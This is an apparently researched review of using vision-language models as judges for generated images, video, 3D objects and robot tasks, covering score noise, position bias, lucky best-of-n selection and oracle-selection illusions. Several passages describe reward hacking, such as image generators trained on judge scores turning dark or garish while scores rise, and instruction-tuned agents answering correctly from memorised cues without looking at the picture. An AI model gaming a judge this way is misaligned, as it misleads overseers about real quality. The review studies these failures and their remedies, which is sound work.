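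Much of the difficulty was in reading the images. In a test on 98 pairs, GPT-5.4 earned credit for 46.9% when given images and 76.5% when given the simulator's data about the state of the world. Even with accurate data, it failed on almost a quarter of the pairs, so better vision alone would not have eliminated the failures.

An earlier version of the work, *GridWM-Judge*, reports that 13 models' verdicts could flip after harmless changes to the wording, the order of the evidence or how the pictures were rendered. Models better at predicting the result of an action were not reliably more stable. Some weaker models were stable only because they gave nearly the same verdict every time.

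In the later paper, GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict whether it received the frames as one combined picture or as separate images, but it accepted only one of 18 successful runs in either format. GPT-4o was less stable, accepting 28% of the successful runs with the combined picture and 78% with separate images.

The evidence that any particular change shifts verdicts is weaker than these examples suggest. The prompt's wording also differed between the two picture formats. In the tests of order, visual noise and style, none of 180 comparisons stayed statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of tests, though with so few runs the tests could have missed real effects.

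### Smooth motion is not success

Success is harder to judge when a model generated the video. Some developers train video generators, known as world models, to predict what will happen when a robot acts. A generated clip can look sharp and smooth even if the gripper never touches the object. If the reward mixes appearance with success, training may lead the generator to produce clips that look good but show the task failing, which is a form of over-optimisation.

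Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, separate these qualities. Their judge first describes 32 frames without knowing the instruction, much as in D&A. It then turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements and rates task completion (*T*), physical plausibility (*P*) and image quality (*V*). When a verdict is uncertain, it looks again at selected frames and enlarged details, with help from software that tracks motion. The provisional reward is

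$$R = (0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V)(0.5 + 0.5P)$$

If the robot fails completely but moves plausibly in a clear picture, *T* is 0 and both *P* and *V* are 1, so the formula gives a reward of 0.3. A final rule therefore sets the reward to zero if the evidence establishes that the task failed, or if the clip doesn't show enough to tell.

The team tested two models on 60 clips that showed a failure or hid the outcome. When asked for a score directly, Doubao 2.1 Pro gave a positive reward to 50 of the clips and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to 57. With every step of the system except the final rule, the counts were still 48 and 51. Adding the rule reduced the counts to 0 and 3. On 20 other clips that showed real progress, the full system wrongly gave a reward of zero to one clip with Qwen and made no such errors with Doubao.

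Nearly all of the improvement came from the rule that good physics and clear images cannot make up for a failed task. Having the model describe the clip without seeing the instruction had a smaller effect. When the team removed only that step from the full system, each model wrongly rewarded six clips.

The near-perfect result probably won't carry over fully to new clips. The team had used these same clips while revising the system through 16 versions, and the reference labels came from an automatic process rather than people. The count also treats any reward above zero, however small, as an error, which favours a system with a rule that sets rewards to exactly zero.

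### Does the robot know that it will fail?

All of these judges watch from outside. A robot's own control model might instead estimate its chance of success while it works, which would be a form of self-assessment. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this with four models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The models choose each movement from a fixed set of options and assign every option a probability. For a movement with *D* parts, such as a shift to the left or the closing of the gripper, the confidence is the average probability of the chosen options:

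$$c = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \max_k p_k^{(d)}$$

Zollo and Zemel compared this number with the actual success rate over 500 simulated attempts for each set of tasks. In the cases they followed over time, calibration improved until about halfway through an attempt and then levelled off or got worse. The difference in confidence between successful and failed attempts also tended to be largest around the middle.

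Confidence could remain high after a failure because it applies to the next movement rather than the whole task. A robot that has knocked over a bottle may still have high confidence in its next arm movement. Confidence is therefore more useful as an early warning than as a measure of whether the task succeeded.

Averaging confidence over several wordings of the instruction made the warning more accurate. The researchers had a language model write 20 paraphrases of each instruction and averaged the confidence across them, while the robot still followed the original. This reduced calibration error by up to about 40% for one model, OpenVLA. The gains were smaller for the other three models, and for one of them, two of the four error measures rose slightly.

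Zollo and Zemel also sketched a rule for stopping a robot that is putting a wine bottle on a rack. The robot stops if it is close to an object and its confidence is in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task. The rule would have stopped one attempt before the robot knocked the bottle over, but it would also have stopped another that went on to succeed. It also used each attempt's final length to work out the stage, and a robot would have to estimate that length during the attempt.

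## What happens to scores over repeated rounds of revision?

A system that revises its own work usually reports rising scores. In the ComfyUI loop described at the start, the score for one request climbed from 0.31 to 0.96. A rise like this can have four causes, and only one of them is better work. Suppose a draft's score in round *t* is

$$S_t = Q_t + T_t + D_t + E_t$$

*Q* is quality as people see it. *T* is what the draft gains by matching the judge's particular preferences, such as a preference for dark images. *D* is how lenient the judge is in that round, so if it becomes half a point more lenient, every score rises by half a point. *E* is chance error, which raises scores when a system keeps whichever draft happened to score well.

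| Why the score rose | Part that changed | What a check would find |
|---|---|---|
| Better work | *Q* | People also prefer the later draft |
| Lucky scores | *E* | The chosen draft scores lower when the judge scores it again |
| The judge's tastes | *T* | The same judge still likes the draft, but people don't |
| A shifting scale | *D* | The judge now gives the unchanged first draft a higher score too |

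Scoring the chosen draft again exposes only errors that change from run to run. If the judge makes the same error on that draft every time, its score will stay inflated. Self-preference doesn't need its own row, because a constant bonus for the model's own work raises scores equally in every round.

### How much of the best score is luck?

Suppose a system makes four drafts and delivers the one with the highest score. Each score is the draft's quality plus an independent chance error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of four random values from a bell curve lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the best score at

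$$1.03 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.46$$

above average. Quality contributes half of the variance in the scores, so on average it also accounts for half of any score's distance from the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,S = \frac{S}{2}$$

The delivered draft is therefore only about 0.73 better than average, and the rest of its lead is luck. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of drafts, and its last column covers the case where all the drafts are equally good.

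| Drafts | Lead of the best score | Real lead in quality | Lead of the best score if the drafts are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |

Choosing by score is still worthwhile in this example. A perfect judge would pick a draft 1.03 above average, and the noisy judge achieves about 71% of that gain. But reporting 1.46 as the improvement would overstate it.

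Successive drafts by one model are probably closer in quality than this. If the standard deviation of quality is half that of the scoring error, quality accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores, and four fifths of the highest-scoring draft's lead comes from error.

*WorldJen* found noise in the scores with a standard deviation of about 0.47 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If a loop with this much noise produced four equally good drafts and plotted the best score so far, the curve would rise on average by 0.27 points by the second draft, 0.40 by the third and 0.48 by the fourth. It could never fall, and it would flatten out as a curve of real improvement might.

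In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, Jiang (2026) classifies self-improving systems by how many attempts they can practically make and how accurate their feedback can be. Visual generation systems can make many attempts but get inaccurate feedback, the combination that produces the most scores that are high by luck. The classification is a judgment, since nobody has measured these two limits on a common scale.

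### A gain that needed the answer key

A related illusion arises when researchers use the correct answer to pick the best attempt, a practice called oracle selection. A deployed system can't do this because it doesn't have the correct answer.

Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, found that an apparent gain from revision came entirely from oracle selection. Grounding means locating something in a picture from a description, such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left". The model draws a box, sees it in red on the picture, and gets two chances to correct it. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

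They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 2,400 examples. The first version learned from corrections written by a larger model. The second was then trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded overlap with the true box. Training thus included an external reward, but the model had none when it revised its answers on 505 test images. The table shows how often the chosen box was correct under different rules for choosing among the three.

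| Which box the system delivers | Trained on corrections | With reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|
| The first, with no revision | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| The last | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| The one at which the box stops moving much | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| The one the model is most confident in | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| The best, according to the answer key | 82.0 | 82.0 |

The original model also scored 79.6% when asked once. Every rule that a deployed system could use did worse than keeping the first box, but an earlier version of the paper reported only the 82.0% and concluded that revision worked.

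Random revisions would also have raised the oracle figure, because the best of three boxes can never be worse than the first. The extra 2.4 percentage points correspond to about 12 of the 505 images.

To test whether the model could find those cases itself, Tripathy and Krishnan asked it whether each red box was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". That probability had a correlation of about 0.22 with the box's actual overlap, and it averaged about 40% although most of the boxes were correct.

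After reinforcement learning, the box with the highest confidence was the best of the three 84.6% of the time. The first box was the best about 90% of the time, so always keeping the first box would have worked better than choosing by the model's confidence.

The model also made little use of the red box. When the researchers secretly drew the true box in place of the model's own, the model corrected 14% to 18% of its wrong first answers, compared with 11% to 13% when it saw its own box. Drawing a wrong box didn't move the next answer toward it either, but it still made that answer worse.

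The untrained model did worst. After two revisions, its last box was right only 17.0% of the time. The paper reports 48.7% for the best of its boxes and attributes the fall from 79.6% to revision. But if those boxes include the first one, the first can't have been right more than 48.7% of the time, and much of the fall must have come before any revision, perhaps from the longer instructions.

Tripathy and Krishnan propose that studies of revision report three numbers: accuracy without revision, accuracy under the best usable stopping rule, and oracle accuracy. Two differences follow from them:

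- The gain from revising is the best revising rule's accuracy minus the accuracy without revision. It is negative for both models, at −7.3 and −3.2 percentage points if the confidence rule counts. The paper gives −11.1 and −3.8 because it leaves that rule out.
- The oracle gap is the oracle accuracy minus the best accuracy under any usable rule, including the rule of never revising. It is 2.4 and 2.6 points.

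The protocol requires researchers to set the list of stopping rules in advance. Otherwise, they could try many rules on the test set and report the one that happened to do best, which would be an indirect form of selecting on the test results. Tasks without an answer key would need human ratings instead.

The result comes from one model with four billion parameters, one kind of task and one wording of the self-check. A stronger model might well judge its boxes better. The starting error was also low, which left little room for improvement. In contrast, almost half of the first images failed in the image-repair test by Han and colleagues, and revision guided by a separate judge clearly helped.

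### Accepting only higher scores

A loop can avoid delivering a bad revision by rejecting any draft that scores lower than the best one so far. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) used this rule to train small models to write web pages. The model writes the code, a browser renders it, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores three screenshots and suggests changes. Pages that fail to render get a score of zero.

The team first tried penalising revisions that scored lower, but the model learned to avoid the penalty by revising less often. They replaced the penalty with Forced Optimization, which accepts a revision only if it scores higher than the best so far. Any margin is enough, and no revision is scored twice. If a revision is rejected, the model tries again, up to ten times per round.

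The accepted scores can only go up, and the paper describes the resulting sequences as steadily improving. Chance alone would produce nearly the same picture. Suppose that a first draft and ten revisions are equally good, and that their scores differ only through independent errors with no ties. Each of the eleven is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that at least one revision beats the first draft is

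$$\frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

A rule without a margin would therefore indicate an improvement nine times out of ten even when there was none. Coarse scores with many ties would lower this figure, because the rule rejects ties.

The rule can still help training, because accepted revisions are better on average whenever the scores contain some information about quality. With Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average score on 300 web tasks from 25.84 to 27.88 out of 100. Those scores came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a different model from the training judge, so the gain can't be due to errors specific to that judge.

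Other evidence is about the whole system, not the rule alone. Five people compared pages by the trained and original models on 100 tasks. The majority rated the trained model's page better on 50, worse on 20 and about the same on 30. The pass rate on one set of program checks also rose, from 65.0% to 67.5%. A version trained on the judge's scores without the revision loop fell slightly below the original model on those checks, to 63.25%, even though its visual score rose. The drop is small enough to be chance, but it shows why a visual score shouldn't be the only measure.

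### One judge that reviews, chooses and remembers

The evidence is harder to read in Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ManimAgent*. Their system reads a section of a scientific paper and writes a program for a short teaching animation, using the Python library Manim. GPT-5.5 reviews four frames and gives scores out of 100 for logical flow, layout and accuracy. The average of the three has several uses:

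- It ends the revision at 90 or above. Otherwise, the system makes up to two visual revisions.
- It determines which version the system delivers, namely the highest-scoring one.
- It controls the memory. A version that scores at least 85 enters the memory as an example to follow, and a revision that gains at least 5 points enters as a lesson about a mistake.

The memory also stores every repair that turned a crashing program into a working one. These records don't depend on the judge's opinion.

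Jiang and colleagues recognised that the judge's own scores couldn't show whether the memory helped, so they froze the memory at different sizes and ran the system on new tasks. For 25 of these tasks, 54 volunteers rated the first version of each video, made before the judge had selected or revised anything within the task. The volunteers didn't know which system had made which video.

| What the system could look up | "Usable" votes from people | Rounds of repair |
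|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with no memory section in the prompt | 68.5% | 12.2 |
| An empty memory | 62.0% | 12.2 |
| 50 records | 66.7% | 11.3 |
| 100 records | 75.0% | 10.8 |
| 200 records | 84.9% | 6.5 |
| Records shuffled between tasks | 69.6% | 11.3 |
| Public Manim documentation and examples | 83.3% | 11.4 |

Human-rated success rose from 62.0% to 84.9% as the memory grew. Yet on 37 videos rated by both the judge and people, the judge's scores correlated at −0.17 with human quality ratings. The judge's pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with human verdicts 49% of the time, with a kappa of −0.07.

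The human ratings were very inconsistent too. Kappa between raters was −0.01 for whether a video was usable, so they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Even a good judge's scores can't correlate well with ratings like these. With 37 videos, the result is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.16. The observed correlation of −0.17 is therefore weak evidence that the judge is bad, though no one has shown that it works well.

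Averages over many votes can be informative even when individual votes are noisy. The paper reports 50 sets of quality ratings for the empty memory and 53 for the full one. If the usability votes had the same totals, the rates are 31 of 50 and 45 of 53, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The two conditions without memory differ by 6.5 points, although the only intended difference is a pair of empty sections in the prompt, which suggests how large the noise is. The gain from memory is 22.9 points over the lower of the two conditions and 16.4 over the higher, and the smaller gain is about twice its standard error. Comparing votes on the same tasks would give a better estimate, but the team deleted the individual ratings after 14 days, as planned.

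If the memory did help, the accuracy of the judge's scores may have contributed little. Public documentation and examples, which the judge never screened, did almost as well with people. Storing every lesson about a mistake, without requiring a 5-point gain, gave 81.8%, and using a weaker reviewer gave 80.0%. Relevant examples of working code seem to account for most of the benefit.

People liked the first versions about equally whether the system used its own memory or public examples, but using its own memory nearly halved the number of repair rounds. The memory may have prevented crashes. It may also have steered the system toward outputs this judge approves, since the judge had approved the examples in it. The count can't distinguish these explanations because it includes both crash repairs and revisions the judge requested.

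With memories of 250 to 400 records, the judge's scores stay between 86.3 and 86.7, and the average number of repair rounds stays between 6.6 and 6.9. The paper gives no human ratings for these sizes, so it is unknown whether people would have noticed any change.

### When training exaggerates small differences

Training can fit the work to a judge's scoring much more closely than a few revisions can. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on scores from two existing reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences. With UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, the colours became garish and quality collapsed after about 160 training steps, again while the scores rose.

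The training method, GRPO, makes a group of images for each prompt and turns their scores into advantages, which determine how strongly the generator learns from each image:

$$A_i = \frac{\text{score}_i - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If four similar images score 3.50, 3.51, 3.52 and 3.53, their standard deviation is about 0.011, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would give the same advantages. A difference of 0.03 therefore affects the generator's training as much as a difference of 3, even if the small difference reflects only the judge's slight bias toward darker pictures. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. Over many steps, this effect pushes the generator toward whatever the judge slightly overrates.

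Their remedy is to compare every pair of images in the group and use each image's share of wins as its reward. On a benchmark of 600 prompts, this raised the generator's score from 61.30 to 69.46, while training on UnifiedReward's scores raised it to 63.62. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the benchmark; it had also written the training prompts but supplied none of the rewards. The images also kept their normal appearance in the examples shown.

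The pairwise judge was a different model, so the team ran a control. They kept UnifiedReward's scores but converted them into win rates, giving an image a win over every image with a lower score. This greatly reduced the darkening and raised the benchmark score slightly, to 64.32.

The control supports using win rates but makes the explanation look incomplete. In the example above, the four images win 0, 1, 2 and 3 of their comparisons. The method then divides by the standard deviation again, which gives the same advantages as before (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34), so converting scores to win rates doesn't stop it from exaggerating tiny differences.

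Converting raw scores to win rates limits the influence of a single extreme score. In the team's groups of eight, an outlier's advantage can reach 2.65 with raw scores but only 1.53 with win rates, so an image much darker than the rest gets no larger an advantage than one that barely beats them. This may be why the control helped, although the paper includes no test of that explanation.

Three other automatic quality scores, which the team had not used for training, would not have revealed the problem, because all three rose slightly after training on HPSv2 or UnifiedReward. The models behind those scores may have similar preferences to the reward models, or the team may have measured the scores before the worst damage occurred. The score on the prompt benchmark did fall after training on HPSv2, from 61.30 to 58.77. Chen and Pan saw a similar split between measures in models trained on their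 own scores.

### Right answers with the wrong evidence

Some damage can occur even when the signal is correct. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VISIONSI*, studied agents that improve their written instructions while the model stays fixed. The agents answer questions about pictures and draw boxes around the parts they consider relevant. An answer key determines which new instructions to keep, so these agents improve with an external reward.

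GEPA, a widely used method for revising instructions, raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points across three models. When the researchers blurred the whole picture, 3.8 points of that gain remained, so about half of the improvement didn't depend on seeing the picture clearly.

For example, when asked what a bus was made of, the agent correctly answered "metal" both before and after the revision, but it drew its box around the bus the first time and around a bicycle the second. The new instructions included "metal" as a sample answer to questions about materials, and the agent kept giving that answer even when the picture was too blurred to see.

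Jin and colleagues call it evidence drift when a revision makes the agent's answers more accurate but its boxes less accurate. On one set of robot pictures, the second method they examined had tiny effects, raising accuracy from 17.1% to 17.6% and lowering the average overlap between the agent's boxes and the true ones from 10.5% to 10.1%. On the same pictures, GEPA raised accuracy to 29.0% and hardly changed the overlap. Jin and colleagues didn't count how often a revision improves answers and worsens boxes, so their results show that evidence drift occurs but not how common it is.

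The agent's boxes may also differ from what the model used to reach its answer. The test with blurred pictures avoids this problem and is stronger evidence. Its result is a warning for systems without an external reward, because even with an accurate signal, what the signal did not measure got worse. The risk is greater with a judge's score, because the judge can also be wrong about what it does measure.

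The proposed remedy also gives the agent credit for boxes that cover the parts of the picture the answer depends on. It finds these parts by blurring a region and measuring how much the model's support for the correct answer falls. On the robot pictures, adding this credit and a better way of grouping the training questions to GEPA raised accuracy to 34.8% and box overlap to 37.3%. Without the credit for boxes, accuracy was almost as high, at 32.4%, but overlap was only 16.6%.

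### A different judge for the final check

Using a different judge for the final grading can reveal work that merely suits the training judge. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) did this in *Judging to Improve*, where they tried to get TRELLIS, an open model that turns a photograph into a 3D object, to make better furniture without human ratings. A companion study, *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality* (2026), had found that easily computed measures of the object's geometry were a weak guide to quality and that CLIP scores were no better than chance, so the team trained on preferences from a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, instead. InternVL3-8B did the final comparisons.

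TRELLIS first generated several versions of the same object, and the training judge chose the better one in each pair, with each pair shown in both orders. The judge's choice changed with the order in 15 of 16 pairs. In the companion study, which compared two generators, this happened in about 26% of pairs.

Asaria and colleagues plausibly infer that the versions were too similar to rank, but they wrongly describe a reversal rate near 100% as random. A judge that guessed independently each time would reverse its preference in half of the pairs. Reversing nearly every time means the judge kept choosing the same position, first or second, regardless of which version was there. If a revision loop always showed the new draft in that position, the judge could keep approving revisions that changed nothing.

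The team paired normal outputs with deliberately poor ones, which TRELLIS made in 2 steps instead of 25, so that the judge could see a difference. The judge then chose the normal output 89% of the time, and the team trained on these pairs.

None of the six training methods beat the original model. The best result, a win rate of 0.50 on eight test objects against a target of 0.65, came from a small add-on that repaired the model's reading of badly damaged photographs. Most of the other methods had a win rate of 0.00. The team describes many of their outputs as practically identical to the original's, so these zeros may be due more to discarded verdicts than to actual losses.

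In an early test on two objects, the method won every time. The team rightly dismissed this result after testing eight objects, on which the win rate was 0.50. Eight objects are still too few for a precise figure, and no people rated them. The study also doesn't report how the training judge would have graded the finished models, so readers can't tell how much a single judge would have exaggerated the improvement.

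The experiment showed that, without a reference picture, the judge could prefer a clean object with the wrong shape. One rendering style also made broken objects look whole, and the judge accepted them until the team switched to images that showed the surfaces more clearly. A generator trained on those judgments could have learned to make clean but wrong objects.

### A judge that learned from people

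*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest case for using a judge's score to guide revision. Its judge, an eight-billion-parameter model, writes a critique before scoring an image from 1 to 4 on aspects such as faithfulness to the prompt and physical quality.

The training used about 80,000 pairs of images for which people's preferences were already known. It had three stages:

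1. A larger VLM saw each pair and the human preference and wrote reasons for it.
2. The same VLM then had to work out the preference from the pair and those reasons alone. About 72% of the explanations passed this test, and the team discarded the rest.
3. The smaller model learned to write the reasons and scores without being told the preference.

Using this judge as the reward for reinforcement learning raised FLUX.1-dev's benchmark score from 60.97 to 70.34. Using Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model four times as large, as the judge instead raised it to 66.53. With a reward that gave only a number, without reasons, the score fell slightly from its starting point, to 60.12. In the examples from training, the new judge's scores and the quality of the pictures rose together.

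The judge can also guide revision. If any aspect of an output scores below 3, the judge's critique becomes a new prompt and the generator tries once more. On an image-editing benchmark, an open editing model's score rose from 3.52 to 3.84 with reinforcement learning and to 4.01 with revision. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 4.01 comes from revision alone or from revision combined with reinforcement learning.

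Wang and colleagues argue that having to justify a score makes it harder to inflate. Their results fit this argument, since both judges that gave reasons did better than the one that gave only a number, but the judges also differed in size and training. The gap between the two that gave reasons suggests that learning from people's preferences mattered as well. In a direct test, the final judge agreed with people on 64.2% of image pairs. A model of the same size that had learned to copy the larger VLM's judgments, without seeing human preferences, agreed on 57.4%.

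This success therefore doesn't show that a model can improve by relying on its own opinion alone, because human preferences entered the system before the loop began. The experiment also tests only one round of revision, so it doesn't show what would happen to the scores after five or ten. The main results are benchmark scores, not new human ratings.

### Has anyone seen the scale itself move?

In principle, a shift in the scoring scale is easy to measure by scoring the same images early and late and comparing the averages. The reported results of the revision and training experiments above don't include this comparison, so they don't show how much of a rise in scores came from a change in the scale.

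The direct measurements of score changes come from tests other than repeated revision. Scores shifted most when a newer model replaced the judge, with GPT-5.4 passing far fewer of the good clock drawings than GPT-5 had. Adding text to the prompt, such as the sentences about hospitals and old scanners, also changed scores. Rerunning the judge barely changed the overall averages in *WorldJen*.

Other papers mention drift only as a claim or a concern. Li and colleagues list "metric drift" as a risk of their method but do not measure it. Wang and colleagues state that general-purpose VLMs give very different scores to images of similar quality when scoring them separately. This would be noise, which moves scores both up and down, rather than a steady rise.

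A system's design gives some indication of the risk that scores rise because the judge's scoring has shifted. In *ReLook* and *Pref-GRPO*, the judge's weights stay fixed throughout training, so a rise in scores is more likely to come from changes in the work than from changes in how the judge scores it. In *ManimAgent*, the animation judge receives only the source text, the plan and the current frames in each round, not earlier scores. A judge's scoring can shift more easily if earlier drafts and praise stay in its prompt, if a provider updates the model during a long project, or if the judge trains along with the model that produces the work.

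Scoring a fixed set of images in an early round and again in a late one would show whether a given system's scoring had changed, and anchored ranking already uses such images. With noise like that in *WorldJen*, 44 images would be enough to measure the change in the average score with a standard error of about 0.1 points. That is precise enough to detect a shift of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

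## Which changes to the grading procedure make scores more trustworthy?

Rescoring old images shows whether a judge's scoring standard has changed, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate. To improve accuracy, a developer has to change what the judge sees, what questions it answers, or how the system uses its answers. Describe and Assess has the judge describe a video before it sees the task, and BIRCH has the judge correct each answer before comparing the answers.

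### Asking in both orders

To guard against judges that favour whichever item comes first, Lyu and colleagues counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when they reversed the order. Suppose the judge picks the first item when

$$d + b > 0$$

where *d* is how much better the first item looks to it and *b* is a bonus for coming first. Reversing the order flips the sign of *d* but not of *b*, so the judge picks the same item twice only if *d* is larger in size than *b*. The procedure therefore throws out pairs whose difference, as the judge sees it, is too small to outweigh its position bias.

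*A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality* applied this to 3D models of 60 objects. Two generators each made a version of every object from a photograph, and the researchers damaged a copy of each version by deleting parts of its surface. The four versions form six pairs per object, or 360 in all, and the procedure kept 262. A second judge from another model family agreed with the first on 83% of the 120 pairs both judged (kappa 0.66). In one illustrative case, with no sample size given, correcting for order raised an estimate of agreement from 0.333 to 0.714. Nobody rated the objects by hand, so the study doesn't show whether the judges are right when they agree.

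The method doubles the number of calls and discards a larger share of the difficult pairs. It kept 79% of the pairs that compared two intact versions, or an intact version with its own damaged copy, but only 66% of the pairs that mixed different generators with damage. The two judges also agreed less often on those mixed pairs. A revision loop produces mostly close pairs, so the method would probably discard even more of them. The loop should treat a discarded verdict as a tie and keep the old draft.

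Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. A judge that always prefers shinier surfaces will pick the same object in both orders. Keeping only consistent verdicts also doesn't help when the judge is given too many images to compare. When Asaria and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B seven images at once, swapping the order reversed its verdict on every pair. No verdicts would have been left to keep, so they cut the comparison to two images.

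### Hiding the original among the candidates

*Looks Right, Works Right* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) catches some bad rankings by adding a candidate whose correct rank is known. In its benchmark, MobileForge, six models rebuild 29 real mobile apps from screenshots, and a judge ranks the six versions of a screen by how closely they match the original design. The team adds the original screenshot as an unlabelled seventh candidate. It is identical to the design the judge is comparing against, so a judge that has made the comparison must rank it first. If the judge ranks it lower, the team discards the ranking and runs the call again.

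A judge that ranked seven images at random would put the original first one time in seven. One correct placement is modest evidence, but three in a row would happen by chance once in 343 attempts. Rerunning calls that fail to put the original first weakens the check, because a random judge would pass after seven attempts on average, and its order for the other six images would still be random. The share of calls that pass on the first attempt is more informative, and Wu and colleagues use the pass rate to choose their judge.

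On 33 test screens, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed nearly every time, while GPT-5.1 passed about 35% of the time. GPT-5.1's written reasons show that it had recognised the original. It wrote that the original "is not an independent candidate" and often ranked it last. Its failures came from how it interpreted the instructions rather than from poor vision, and a clearer prompt might have fixed them.

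With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.716 with human rankings on 55 screens, so about 86% of pairs were in the same order if there were no ties. The judge and the people chose the same winner 83.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues do not report a comparable figure for the same judge without the hidden original, so it is unknown how much the check contributed. In a small trial with five versions of each of three screens, ranking took only 9 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders took 60.

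Recognising an exact copy is much easier than ordering six imperfect ones, so a judge can pass the check and still rank the rest badly. A ranking, like a pairwise verdict, doesn't show whether any candidate is good. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.906 out of 1 on the ranking measure, which gives more credit for higher places, but its screens averaged only 2.99 out of 5 when the judge scored them separately.

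An open-ended request, such as one for a sandstone palace, has no original to hide, so a developer could instead damage a copy of one candidate and require the judge to rank it below the undamaged version. If the damage were small, this test would be harder than one that uses an exact copy.

### The judge, the views or the wording?

*3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared several grading choices in one experiment. Eight models judged 1,006 3D objects from two versions of a generator made by the game company Roblox, answering yes or no for each of nine defects, such as missing parts or blurry textures. The experiment tested every combination of three camera arrangements, seven types of image and four versions of the instructions, 84 procedures in all. In this factorial design, every model used every procedure, so no model looked better just because it had clearer pictures.

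Trained annotators gave each object at least three labels, or five in the final set, and the majority vote served as the human standard. The team measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a correlation for yes-or-no answers that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The table shows the difference between the best and worst option in average MCC for the five shape defects.

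| Choice | Options tested | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Eight models | about 0.17 |
| Type of image | Colour, depth, surface direction and combinations | about 0.02 |
| Camera views | 6 views, or 14 in either of two arrangements | about 0.02 |
| Instructions | From one-sentence definitions to a full rubric with a checklist | about 0.01 |

The choice of judge model mattered far more than anything else, and it also affected conclusions about the generators. People found a significant difference between the two versions on six of the nine defects. Five judges pointed to the same version as people did on five of those six, while Mistral Small 3.1 did so on none.

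Changing the instructions had little effect, but all four versions began with the same text and asked for the same yes-or-no answers, so this result doesn't contradict the larger effects of switching from scores to comparisons. The averages also don't show that a type of image that helped one judge could hurt another. Fourteen views were no better than six, so using six saves money. The best procedure overall used six colour views and the checklist. Replacing the checklist with one-sentence definitions barely changed the MCC for shape (0.147 against 0.150) but lowered it from 0.082 to 0.051 for texture.

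Separately from the factorial design, Zhao and colleagues compared the trained annotators' labels on 129 objects with those of two 3D artists who had written the rubric. The two groups agreed less on texture (kappa 0.16) than on shape (kappa 0.44), and the artists reported more texture defects. A developer who tunes a judge on one group's texture labels may just be training it to match that group's threshold for defects.

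The team also compared people with judges by holding out one annotator per object and scoring both against the majority of the other four. On shape, the held-out annotators scored 0.316 and the best judge scored 0.259. GPT-6 Astra, which came out later, scored 0.301 on shape against the majority of all five annotators. The earlier best judge scored only about 0.20 to 0.22 against all five, so GPT-6 Astra may already match a trained annotator on shape. On texture, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.169 and the held-out annotators scored 0.289.

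### Yes-or-no criteria and the scene file

Another change is to have the grader answer questions with definite answers instead of giving a general impression. *BlenderWorld* also checks each question against the evidence that can answer it. A VLM judges 42% of the criteria from rendered pictures. For the other 58%, an agent opens the Blender file and inspects the objects, their dimensions and the scene's settings.

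Pictures of a scene can be insufficient for grading it. In one task, GPT-6-Astra was asked for two people inspecting a soybean field, and its scene looked right from the submitted camera. From the side, the people vanished, because the model had pasted photographs of them onto flat panels. Inspecting the file reveals that the panels have no volume, whatever the camera angle.

To test the scoring, three people compared the works in each of 150 pairs, and at least two of them agreed on 147. The next table shows how often the preferences of the judge, GPT-5.6-terra, matched the majority. Close pairs are those whose overall scores differed by less than 10 points out of 100, averaged over three judge models.

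| Score used | All 147 pairs | 70 close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no criteria | 73.5% | 51.4% |
| Eight ratings from 1 to 10 | 79.6% | 64.3% |
| Average of both | 83.0% | 68.6% |

The criteria alone matched people's judgments less often than the general ratings did. Ties may explain part of this, because two works can easily get the same total on a short list of criteria, and the test counts a tie as wrong unless people also called the pair equal. People may also have preferred the better-looking work when both met the brief. The criteria and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 across 2,899 works, so each carried information that the other lacked, and averaging them helped.

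The benchmark doesn't report agreement with and without the file inspection, so the gain from inspecting the file is unknown. The procedure also takes a lot of labor and computation. GPT-5.6-Sol drafted the criteria, at least two models reviewed them, and people checked them too. Every submission then needs eight new renders and an agent to examine the file.

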